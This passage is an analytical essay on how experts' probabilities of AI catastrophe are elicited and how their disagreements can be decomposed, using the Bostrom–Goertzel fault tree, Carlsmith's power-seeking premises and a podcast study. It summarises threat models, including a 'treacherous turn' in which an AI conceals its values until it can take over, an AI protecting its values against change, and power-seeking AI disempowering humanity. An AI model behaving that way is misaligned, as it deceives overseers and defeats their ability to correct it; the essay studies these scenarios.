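Unpacking usually raises an estimate, but Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking a category into unrepresentative examples lowered its judged probability. They suggest that people understand a category through its typical members, so an odd example can make the whole category seem less likely. An interviewer who illustrates "AI catastrophe" with a far-fetched accident might therefore get a lower number than one who gives no examples. However, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) describes the usual effect as robust and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel.

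### The number of boxes on the form

The number of options on a form also affects the answers. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities tend towards an equal share for each event listed. They suspect people start from equal shares and don't adjust far enough.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model that combines a person's support for an event with a prior belief of this kind. In a simple version, if b is what the person would say without the bias, n is the number of events on the form, and w is the weight on equal shares, then:

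judged probability = (1 − w) × b + w / n

Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance that AI systems seize power by force, but their answer gives 20% weight to an even split across the options on the form. They would answer 14% on a form with two options, yes and no, and 6% on a form with ten possible futures. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore differ by 8 points because one form listed more options.

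The formula also suggests a partial remedy. Suppose the expert believes there is a 2% chance of a seizure by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. When asked about each date in a separate yes-or-no question, the expert answers 11.6% and 14%. Both answers are much too high, but they differ by 2.4 points, close to the 3-point difference in the expert's beliefs, because subtracting one from the other removes most of the pull towards 50% that they share. So an expert's estimate of how much preventing a race would reduce the risk may be more reliable than their estimate of the risk itself.

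This formula is only a rough guide. For it to produce the Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164%, w would have to be 0.64, and then no answer could be below 32%, but their average for death in hospital was 14%. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, also supports the general effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

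Wording can matter even more than the number of options. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups answered equivalent questions about how deadly various conditions are. For heart attacks, converting the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected gives:

| Question | Typical answer, converted |
|---|---|
| Of every 100,000 people affected, how many die? | 13,011 |
| Given the number affected, how many died? | 3,666 |
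| For each person who died, how many survived? | 131 |
| Given the number who died, how many survived? | 27,477 |
| Actual figure | 16,250 |

The highest answer was about 210 times the lowest. The groups' rankings of the conditions varied less, and all four groups put strokes, heart attacks and cancer among the four deadliest of the thirteen. Two AI experts who answer differently worded questions might likewise give very different probabilities while agreeing about which dangers are greatest.

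### Long chains of steps

Unpacking a catastrophe into alternative routes tends to raise the probability people assign to it. Breaking one route into many necessary steps can make their estimate too low, an error the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Critics have applied the idea to arguments like Carlsmith's, which has six steps.

Yudkowsky's main example is an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Even odds at every stage would give Trump only a 1.6% chance. By late March 2016, prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* says this implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Such figures can sound overconfident to people who have read about overconfidence,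 but someone who refuses to give high probabilities can make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding steps.

Suppose two experts are both nearly certain of an outcome, but neither will put any step toward it above 90%. If one divides the path into three steps and the other into eight, multiplying 90% for each step gives 73% for the first expert and 43% for the second. The 30-point gap comes only from how they divided the path.

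People may also fail to update enough as they move along the chain. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and those steps are often evidence about the later ones. Imagine an expert who is evenly split between two views of AI. On the pessimistic view, each of six steps has a 95% chance, and on the optimistic view each has a 45% chance. Before any step has happened, every one of them looks 70% likely, and multiplying six 70s gives 12%. The correct answer is 37%, because every step that happens makes the pessimistic view more credible:

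| Step | Probability if all earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 6 | 94% |

Yudkowsky's recommendation never to reason in this style seems too strong, since multiplying the correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer, and a chain can show which step two experts dispute. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances of cryonics working. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes the fallacy as a way to get predictive modelling wrong, which would make better inputs the remedy.

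*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* applies the same reasoning to lists of alternatives, where the opposite error is just as easy to make. Ten independent routes to catastrophe give a total risk of 65% if each has a 10% chance, and 18% if each has a 2% chance. An expert who is reluctant to call any route very unlikely will get a high total from a long list, and a higher one still if the list repeats the same route under different names.

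Adding steps joined by AND to a graph tends to bias the total downward, while adding alternatives joined by OR tends to bias it upward. These effects are related, because a list of necessary steps is also a list of ways for the catastrophe not to happen. The experimental evidence is stronger for the effect of alternatives, because the experiments above tested it. The case against long chains relies mostly on arithmetic and on examples like Silver's.

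### Blank sheets and lists of pairs

The procedure can affect the arrows as well as the numbers. An interviewer can hand an expert a blank sheet or go through every pair of nodes and ask whether one affects the other. The pruned fault trees suggest that an expert with a blank sheet will overlook some causes. Asking about every pair would bring up some of them, but it could also produce arrows the expert doesn't really believe in.

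Expert A drew four arrows among race (R), harmful aims (M), failed oversight (O) and catastrophe (X). Four nodes have 12 ordered pairs, so an interviewer who asked about every pair would ask about eight arrows that A didn't draw. If A said yes to two of those, the structural Hamming distance between the graph A drew and the graph from the interview would be 2. That is more than the distance of 1 between A and B, who really disagree about whether racing affects oversight.

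The interviewer would probably add an arrow from R to X that isn't in A's model. If asked whether racing (R) affects the risk of catastrophe (X), A should say yes, although in A's model the whole effect passes through M and O. The extra arrow would make A's graph identical to expert C's. The interviewer can avoid this by asking about each effect with the other nodes held fixed.

### How large a difference has to be

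Most of these experiments gave each version of a question to different people, so they measure the average effect of a procedure but not how much one person's answers vary between sessions. To measure that, each expert has to draw the graph twice by the same procedure. The sessions should be far enough apart for the expert to forget the first drawing, but close enough that news about AI hasn't changed their mind.

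Suppose A draws the arrow from racing to oversight in the first session and leaves it out in the second, while B leaves it out both times. A's two graphs differ by one arrow and B's by none, so the average difference between an expert's own two graphs is 0.5 arrows. The average difference between one of A's graphs and one of B's is also 0.5. The drawings are therefore no evidence that A and B disagree, and the interviewer should ask A directly about that arrow.

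Probabilities need a similar check. If each expert's answers vary between sessions with a standard deviation of s, the gap between one answer from each has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s is 5 percentage points and the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 points about one time in twenty. Averaging two sessions for each expert reduces that threshold to 10 points.

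Repeating the same form can't reveal a bias that the form introduces every time. Giving both experts the same form removes much of that bias from the gap between them, if it suits them equally well. Bernice, who had to guess what Arjun meant by "institutional competence", would still be at a disadvantage on his tree. A fairer form would combine the branches from both experts' trees. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Here, that means spelling out the ways to avoid a catastrophe as well as the ways to cause one. The interviewer can also ask for the total directly and show the expert any conflict with the total from the graph.

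Published models of AI risk don't seem to include a check on how much an expert's answers change when the same questions are asked again. The reviews of Carlsmith's report kept the structure constant, but each reviewer gave only one set of estimates. The gap between one expert's 15% and another's 80% is larger than any shift in the experiments above, so the form of elicitation alone probably doesn't explain it. A gap between 5% and 10% could easily come from the form of elicitation.

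## Same graph, different probabilities

Two experts may accept the same causal graph and disagree only about the probabilities in its tables. This is the easiest case to study, because nobody has to translate one graph into another or guess what a missing arrow means. The remaining task is to measure how much each node contributes to the gap between the experts' overall risk estimates. Several methods do this, but they can give different answers, and all of them are sensitive to how the graph divides the problem into nodes.

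### Bostrom and Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, compared the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Superintelligence here means AI that is far more capable than people across a wide range of tasks. Bostrom made the case for worrying about it in a 2014 book, and Goertzel criticised that case in 2015 and 2016. Baum and colleagues concentrated on three disputes:

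- Whether people can find out what an AI system values while it is still weaker than they are. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system realises that people would reprogram it if they knew its values, behaves well until it is strong enough, and then takes over. Goertzel thinks that a system of middling intelligence would show its bad values before it learned to hide them, because lying consistently is hard. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".
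- Whether people can give an AI system values they would approve of. Bostrom thinks this is very difficult, since a goal like calculating the digits of pi is much simpler than anything resembling human values. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so.
- Whether a system that starts with bad values might acquire better ones by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect the values it has, because a future version with different values would not pursue its present goals. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, which might or might not be ones we would like.

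Baum and colleagues put the disputes into a fault tree in which a catastrophe requires six events. Superintelligence must be possible, someone must build an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and containment must fail, allowing the AI to gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. People must fail to give it safe goals, it must fail to give itself safe goals, and no other agent must deter it. The tree joins these events only with AND gates, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of six numbers.

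Baum and colleagues chose these numbers to represent Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments, and set the probabilities of the three undisputed events to 1. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied any of the numbers.

| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 |
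| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The containment figures are close together because reading an AI's values is only one part of containing it. Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also think the totals are probably too high, because it isn't certain that anyone will create a self-improving AI. If both experts gave that event a probability of 0.5, both totals would halve and each node would still account for the same share of the gap. But if they gave it different probabilities, the model would miss part of their disagreement.

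The tree also leaves out a danger in Goertzel's view. Baum and colleagues point out that if all minds converge on the same values, an AI that people had given good values could drift towards bad ones. In the tree, catastrophe is impossible once people have given the AI safe goals, so no choice of probabilities can represent this danger.

### Three ways to split the gap

The unrounded totals are 51.3% and 10%, so the gap is 41.3 percentage points. Changing one probability at a time doesn't split this gap exactly, because the separate changes don't add up to 41.3. Putting Bostrom's figure for containment into Goertzel's model raises the total from 10% to 12%, his figure for human goal-setting raises it to 22.5%, and his figure for the AI's own goals raises it to 19%. These increases of 2, 12.5 and 9 points add up to 23.5. Putting Goertzel's figures into Bostrom's model one at a time, in the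 same order, lowers the total by 8.6, 28.5 and 24.3 points, which add up to 61.4.

The sums don't match the gap because the effect of each number depends on the others. Human goal-setting matters little if containment will probably work anyway, and a lot if everything else is likely to go wrong. If we change all three numbers in succession, the changes do add up to 41.3 points, but the amount we attribute to each node depends on the order. For human goal-setting, the six possible orders give:

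| Numbers already changed to Bostrom's | Increase from changing human goal-setting | Orders in which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 2 |
| Containment | 15.0 points | 1 |
| The AI's own goals | 23.75 points | 1 |
| Both | 28.5 points | 2 |

One solution is to average over all the orders, which gives 20.1 points. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For n nodes it is:

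contribution of a node = (1/n!) × Σ (total just after changing the node − total just before)

where the sum runs over all n! orders.

Another solution is to use logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Bostrom's total is 5.13 times Goertzel's, and the ratios of their three numbers are 1.2, 2.25 and 1.9. So:

ln 5.13 = ln 1.2 + ln 2.25 + ln 1.9
1.635 = 0.182 + 0.811 + 0.642

Dividing each term by 1.635 gives each node's share, and the order no longer matters.

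| Event | Bostrom's number into Goertzel's model | Goertzel's number into Bostrom's model | Share by logarithms | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | +2.0 | −8.6 | 11% | 4.9 |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | +12.5 | −28.5 | 50% | 20.1 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | +9.0 | −24.3 | 39% | 16.3 |
| Sum | 23.5 | −61.4 | 100% | 41.3 |

Every column ranks human goal-setting first because the total is a product. Replacing one expert's figure with the other's multiplies the total by the ratio between them, whatever the other numbers are. All these methods therefore rank the nodes by that ratio, and human goal-setting has the largest, 2.25. The methods would agree on the ranking for any fault tree with only AND gates, so their agreement is not evidence that Baum and colleagues chose the right numbers. Containment would rank first if Goertzel's figure for it were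 below about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

### When the graph is not a simple product

In most causal graphs, the amount each changed probability adds to the total depends on the order of the changes, even after taking logarithms. Suppose two experts accept the four-node graph in which a race makes harmful aims and failed oversight more likely. One keeps the original numbers and gets 6.5%. The other raises the chance of a race from 50% to 90% and the chance of harmful aims in a race from 40% to 80%, and gets 18.3%. Changing the chance of a race first adds 2.8 points, and changing the chance of harmful aims then adds 9. In the other order, harmful aims add 5 points and the race adds 6.8. Logarithms don't remove this dependence because the total combines a case with a race and a case without one. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 4.8 points for the race and 7 for harmful aims.

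Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues developed this method for causal graphs in general in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), to explain changes such as a fall in a retailer's average stock. They replace the old conditional probability tables with the new ones, one node at a time, and average the results over all possible orders of replacement. They also applied the method to the difference between men's and women's incomes, which is closer to comparing two experts because neither group is a later version of the other.

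Shapley values are the only way to divide a gap while satisfying four conditions. The contributions add up to the gap. Two nodes that have the same effect in every combination get the same amount. A node that never has any effect gets zero. A node's contribution to the sum of two quantities is the sum of its contributions to each. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to explain why a machine learning system performs worse on new data, and shows that a table gets zero if it is the same in both cases. Two experts who agree on a node's table can therefore leave that node out of their discussion of the gap, even if it has a large effect on the risk.

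More recent work still averages over the orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the version for a change in a variable's mean. This covers our case because if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its mean is its probability. The number of combinations doubles with each node on which the experts differ, so the calculation can be slow. Twenty such nodes give about a million combinations, though Budhathoki and colleagues note that good approximations exist. They also assume that the graph is the same before and after, so we can't use the method on a disputed arrow without further work.

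The same paper has another method, which compares the experts' whole models and not just their totals. It uses relative entropy, a measure of how strongly data from one model would, on average, count against the other:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

This divides exactly among the nodes, in any order, but it depends on which model we assume is true. If we treat the three events in the Bostrom–Goertzel tree as independent, we get:

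| Event | If Bostrom's numbers are right | If Goertzel's numbers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.49 | 0.83 |

If Goertzel is right, the largest disagreement becomes the one about the AI's own goals. Bostrom's 0.95 leaves only a 5% chance that an AI would give itself safe goals, so seeing one do so would be strong evidence against his estimate. Relative entropy helps find where observations would separate the experts, but it is less useful for explaining the gap in their totals because it also counts disagreements about nodes that have no effect on the outcome.

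### Redrawing the nodes

Merging two nodes can also change the ranking. After people give an AI unsafe goals, containing it or having it improve its own goals could still prevent a catastrophe. An analyst might reasonably combine the failure of both into one node, "nothing saves us afterwards". Bostrom's probability for it would be 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and Goertzel's would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio is 2.28, just above the 2.25 for human goal-setting. The merged node also has a slightly higher Shapley value, 20.8 points compared with 20.5, so human goal-setting is no longer the largest disagreement.

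Splitting a node can do the same. Suppose we split human goal-setting into a first attempt and a later effort to correct mistakes, both of which must fail. The numbers for the two parts are invented, but they multiply to the original 0.9 and 0.4.

| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| First attempt at safe goals fails | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14.7 |
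| Later correction fails | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 15.9 |

The AI's own goals now rank first, even though neither expert has changed their mind. Which disagreement is largest therefore depends partly on how the graph is drawn. Logarithms handle this a little better because the shares of the two new nodes add up to the 50% that human goal-setting had before, and the other shares stay the same. With Shapley values, splitting one node slightly changes the values of the others. But no method determines how finely to divide the problem.

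A more stable approach is to ask what the experts' numbers imply about a particular decision. Baum and colleagues consider confinement, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. Confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but could also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists are isolated, while Goertzel has argued that an open project would be safer.

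Suppose strong confinement would reduce the chance of containment failing by a third but also halve people's chance of giving the AI safe goals. The risk would fall from 51% to 36% in Bostrom's model but rise from 10% to about 12% in Goertzel's. Halving the chance of safe goals adds less risk in Bostrom's model, which puts that chance at only 10%, than in Goertzel's, which puts it at 60%. With these effects, confinement reduces the risk for anyone who puts that chance below 50%, whatever they think about containment or the AI's own goals. The experts therefore disagree about this policy only because they disagree about human goal-setting, and merging the other two nodes would not change that.

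### Carlsmith's six premises

Real experts have supplied numbers for another shared structure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining and keeping power would achieve. The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070 and each assuming the ones before it:

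1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
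5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's numbers gave about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy recruited gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nate Soares, make a good comparison because they are far apart and we have six numbers from each. Soares's come from Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

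| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Soares | Share of the Aschenbrenner–Soares gap by logarithms | Shapley value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 85% | 25% | 16.3 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 100% | 5% | 3.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 90% | 17% | 12.1 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 95% | 8% | 6.4 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 32% | 19.0 |
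| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 100% | 14% | 10.7 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 69% | | |

Changing one number at a time fails almost completely here. The gap is 68.5 points, but putting Soares's numbers into Aschenbrenner's list one at a time gives increases that total only 4.7 points. Putting Aschenbrenner's numbers into Soares's list the same way gives reductions that total 212 points.

Disempowerment is the largest item, and the reviews show a real disagreement behind it. Aschenbrenner expects people to correct failures fairly easily in most scenarios, with help from cybersecurity, control over computing power and other AI systems. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may never be a warning. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, and cites the response to COVID-19 as an example.

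The other shares need more caution. The second, third and fourth premises account for 29% of the gap by logarithms, but Aschenbrenner's figures for them are the same as Carlsmith's. He may have agreed with those figures, or he may have started from Carlsmith's list and changed only the numbers he felt strongly about. The last premise also depends partly on values. Aschenbrenner thought that the values of AI systems in control might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

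These numbers are out of date, especially the ones for timelines. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and as agents they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It would be very hard to defend 25% for the first premise today. If both reviewers moved to 95%, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 2% and Soares's about 77%. The ratio between them would fall from 133 to 39, but the gap would grow from 68.5 to about 75 percentage points. Agreeing about a node can therefore widen the gap, so a node's contribution to the gap can't be defined as the amount by which the gap would shrink if the experts agreed about that node.

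### Three premises instead of six

Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version of the argument, which shows how merging nodes affects real estimates. It drops incentives as a separate premise and combines the last three premises into one. Carlsmith's numbers for the three resulting premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares's are 85%, 95% and 95%. On a log scale, disempowerment accounts for 33% of the gap between their overall estimates in the six-premise version, and alignment difficulty for 31%. In the three-premise version, the combined final premise accounts for 55% and alignment difficulty for 35%. Someone who saw only the short version would probably advise them to focus on what happens after deployment.

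Soares's total also changed, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. Soares had predicted a drop as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy and thought the true figure was higher than both. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* used only two steps, a 60% chance of APS systems by 2035 and about a 50% chance of catastrophe after that, which gives 30%.

Different definitions can also change which premise two experts disagree about. Soares defined dangerous AI more broadly than Carlsmith's APS systems, and warned that this might move some of their disagreement from the final premise of the short version to the one about alignment.

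### The superforecasters

In 2022 and 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a group and updated their answers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the final medians:

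| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Effect on Carlsmith's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | × 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | × 0.13 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | × 0.42 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and that difference alone would double the total to about 10%. But they were so much more optimistic about the last three that their total was 0.2%. Their total was low because they thought the damage would stay limited, not because they doubted that advanced AI was coming or that alignment was hard. Comparing only the totals wouldn't have revealed this.

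When asked for the overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the 0.2% product of their medians. Part of the difference may arise because each median can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual totals. Splitting the probability into premises explains only the 0.2%. Carlsmith also regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics. Without it, the products are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so the ratio between them falls from about 25 to about 10.

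### Reviewers who did not accept the structure

These calculations assume that the experts share a graph, but several of Carlsmith's reviewers gave numbers for a structure they didn't fully accept. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he worried about the effect of so many stages. Eli Lifland thought the premises missed some scenarios and wanted to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody would deploy a dangerous system. One anonymous reviewer wanted a simpler argument. Another gave no figure for alignment difficulty and objected that the framing ignored the connection between catastrophes from misaligned AI and those from people misusing AI.

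Soares made the most basic objection: he thinks several things must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's argument requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. For example, Soares suggests humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says are not his own, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without having all three, for instance if AI arrived sooner but alignment turned out to be manageable.

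We can split the gap between two experts' estimates under either structure. In Soares's version, the probability of survival is a product, so one would take logarithms of that instead of the probability of catastrophe. Shapley values give each node the same contribution whether we count survivals or catastrophes, with the sign reversed. But a split based on Carlsmith's six premises will assign Soares's objection to whichever premises Soares gave high numbers, although he was objecting to how the premises fit together. An interviewer could uncover this disagreement about structure by asking both of them how likely humanity would be to survive if AI arrived within 20 years and the alignment problem was fairly easy.

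## Root disagreements and those that follow from them

Two experts who go through a causal graph node by node can easily count the same disagreement several times. Suppose both accept the four-node model, in which a race between labs makes harmful aims and failed oversight more likely. The first expert keeps the original numbers, and the second changes only the chance of a race, from 50% to 90%.

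| Node | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| R: labs race | 50% | 90% |
| M: harmful aims | 30% | 38% |
| O: oversight fails | 40% | 48% |
| X: catastrophe | 6.5% | 9.3% |

The experts differ on four probabilities. Their difference over the chance of a race is a root disagreement, meaning one that would remain if they settled all the others. The other three are derivative disagreements, which follow from the root. If the experts agreed on the chance of a race, they would also agree on the other three probabilities without further discussion.

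An interviewer can tell root disagreements from derivative ones by asking about each node while holding fixed the nodes that point to it. Both experts put the chance of harmful aims at 40% with a race and 20% without one, so their disagreement about harmful aims derives from their disagreement about how likely a race is. Asking only for overall probabilities can hide a root disagreement. If the second expert thought a race led to harmful aims about 31% of the time instead of 40%, both experts would put the overall chance of harmful aims at 30% but still disagree about how likely a race is and how often it leads to harmful aims.

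A root disagreement is only the earliest one in a given graph, so it may follow from another disagreement in a larger graph. Suppose both experts think that labs will race unless governments sign a treaty, but the first puts the chance of a treaty at 50% and the second at 10%. Once they add a node for the treaty, their disagreement about racing follows from their disagreement about the treaty.

The order of people's reasons can also differ from the order of causes. The second expert might expect a race because of reports that oversight is already failing. If the first expert doesn't believe those reports, the two experts should discuss them first, even though the causal arrow runs from racing to oversight. Anyone who looks for root disagreements in what people have said or written is following their reasons, which may not match their causal graphs.

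### Finding reasons in interviews

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for root disagreements in the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests typically talk for two or three hours. The version of September 2026, which supplies the figures below unless otherwise noted, covers all but two of the first 493 episodes. At most stages, two language models work independently and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision. The procedure has five steps:

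1. Summarise what each guest thinks about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. Extract each conclusion and the premises that support it, including premises that the guest left unstated but the argument needs.
3. Sort the conclusions by topic and label each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. Pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different person, and keep the pairs that conflict.
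5. Find the premises that clash in each pair, and decide which clashes are roots.

The models assign every premise to one of five types.

| Type | What it claims | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Automation widens gaps in wealth |
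| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection requires being deeply understood |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Inequality of education is a serious harm |

Two conclusions conflict if the same person could not hold both. Differences of emphasis and arguments about separate parts of a subject don't count. The models find the roots with what Truong and colleagues call a simulation test. For each conflict, they check whether it would be resolved if the two speakers settled an earlier one. If no earlier conflict would resolve it, it is a root, and a pair of speakers can have several roots.

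Truong and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, which made 9,182 pairs after they excluded those from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as conflicting. They identified 19,499 clashing premises, of which 12,761 were roots, or about 1.7 per conflicting pair. Because each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, the researchers resampled conclusions rather than pairs to calculate the uncertainty.

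They ran the same analysis on conclusions about employment and about human relationships. In the table, the number in brackets is the type's share of all the premises in the paired arguments. We would expect the same share of roots if people were equally likely to dispute a premise of any type.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
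| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk. Evaluative premises make up 11.1%, less than the expected 16.6%, so the speakers seem to disagree more about how AI will behave than about whether extinction would be bad. Truong and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration, in which experts argued directly over several months, reached a similar conclusion.

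The low figure for facts is harder to interpret. Guests often mention facts that nobody disputes, such as the decades of work that made jet engines safe. These raise the expected share of factual roots but not the actual share. People may agree about most of the facts in these interviews partly because speakers choose facts that their audience will accept.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, who helped build the fault tree of Bostrom's and Goertzel's views, argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between the two researchers' arguments, three of which are root disagreements.

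| Root question | LeCun's premise | Yampolskiy's premise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself, and interact with malicious actors | Forecast |
| Can good AI systems make a failure recoverable? | Good systems can be used against rogue ones | An existential risk allows no second chance | Causal |
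| Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | An existential risk allows no second chance | Factual |

The other four disagreements follow from the first root disagreement. If this is right, LeCun and Yampolskiy could skip most of their differences and discuss how fast AI develops and whether people could recover from a failure.

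But the premises in the first row don't contradict each other. Someone could expect superintelligence to emerge gradually, modify itself and encounter malicious people. The two conclusions are also compatible, because a risk can be manageable even if nobody can guarantee permanent safety. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which became safe without any such guarantee. LeCun and Yampolskiy almost certainly disagree, but these statements don't show exactly where. We could learn more by asking each of them how likely an irreversible catastrophe would be within a century if developers added safeguards at each step.

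The diagnosis also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, which used different models and allowed only one root per pair, traced LeCun and Yampolskiy's differences to a single factual disagreement about whether AI can be controlled at all. The later version found three roots, each of a different type. Both versions used the same two interviews, so the new diagnosis didn't come from a change in either expert's views.

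The general pattern was more stable, with causal claims and forecasts more common among the roots than expected in both versions. Definitions were too in the earlier version, but in the later one they made up only about 4% of the roots on existential risk, slightly less than expected. I would trust the study more on what kinds of premises divide the two camps than on the root of any particular pair.

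Truong and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal story. The most common pessimistic story, given by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. On the optimistic side, 10 speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The researchers summarise the debate as whether to see AI as something its makers design and control or as a process whose behaviour those makers can't foresee. The interviews span years of rapid progress, so some of those optimists may have since changed their minds.

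### Jobs and human relationships

Forecasts make up nearly half the root disagreements in the debate about jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI or automation to eliminate jobs, but the models found four root disagreements between the two men. Two are about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. The other two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average but harms many people calls for an emergency response. Better data on wages and employment would help with the first two but wouldn't settle the disagreements about values.

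Some of the disputes about jobs may not be real disagreements. The economist Paul Krugman said he did not see robots taking all our jobs. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted displacement would be modest for five years and then increase rapidly, starting with routine work. The models found two root disagreements between them, one about the present and one about the future. But software could replace a large share of routine work without robots taking all the jobs, so Krugman and Lee could both be right.

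On relationships, only 265 of 1,030 pairs conflicted. Both root disagreements the models found are about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such results in his own interview, but argued that real human interaction is preferable. Kuyda and Huberman could share the same causal model of chatbots' effects and still disagree about whether people should use them.

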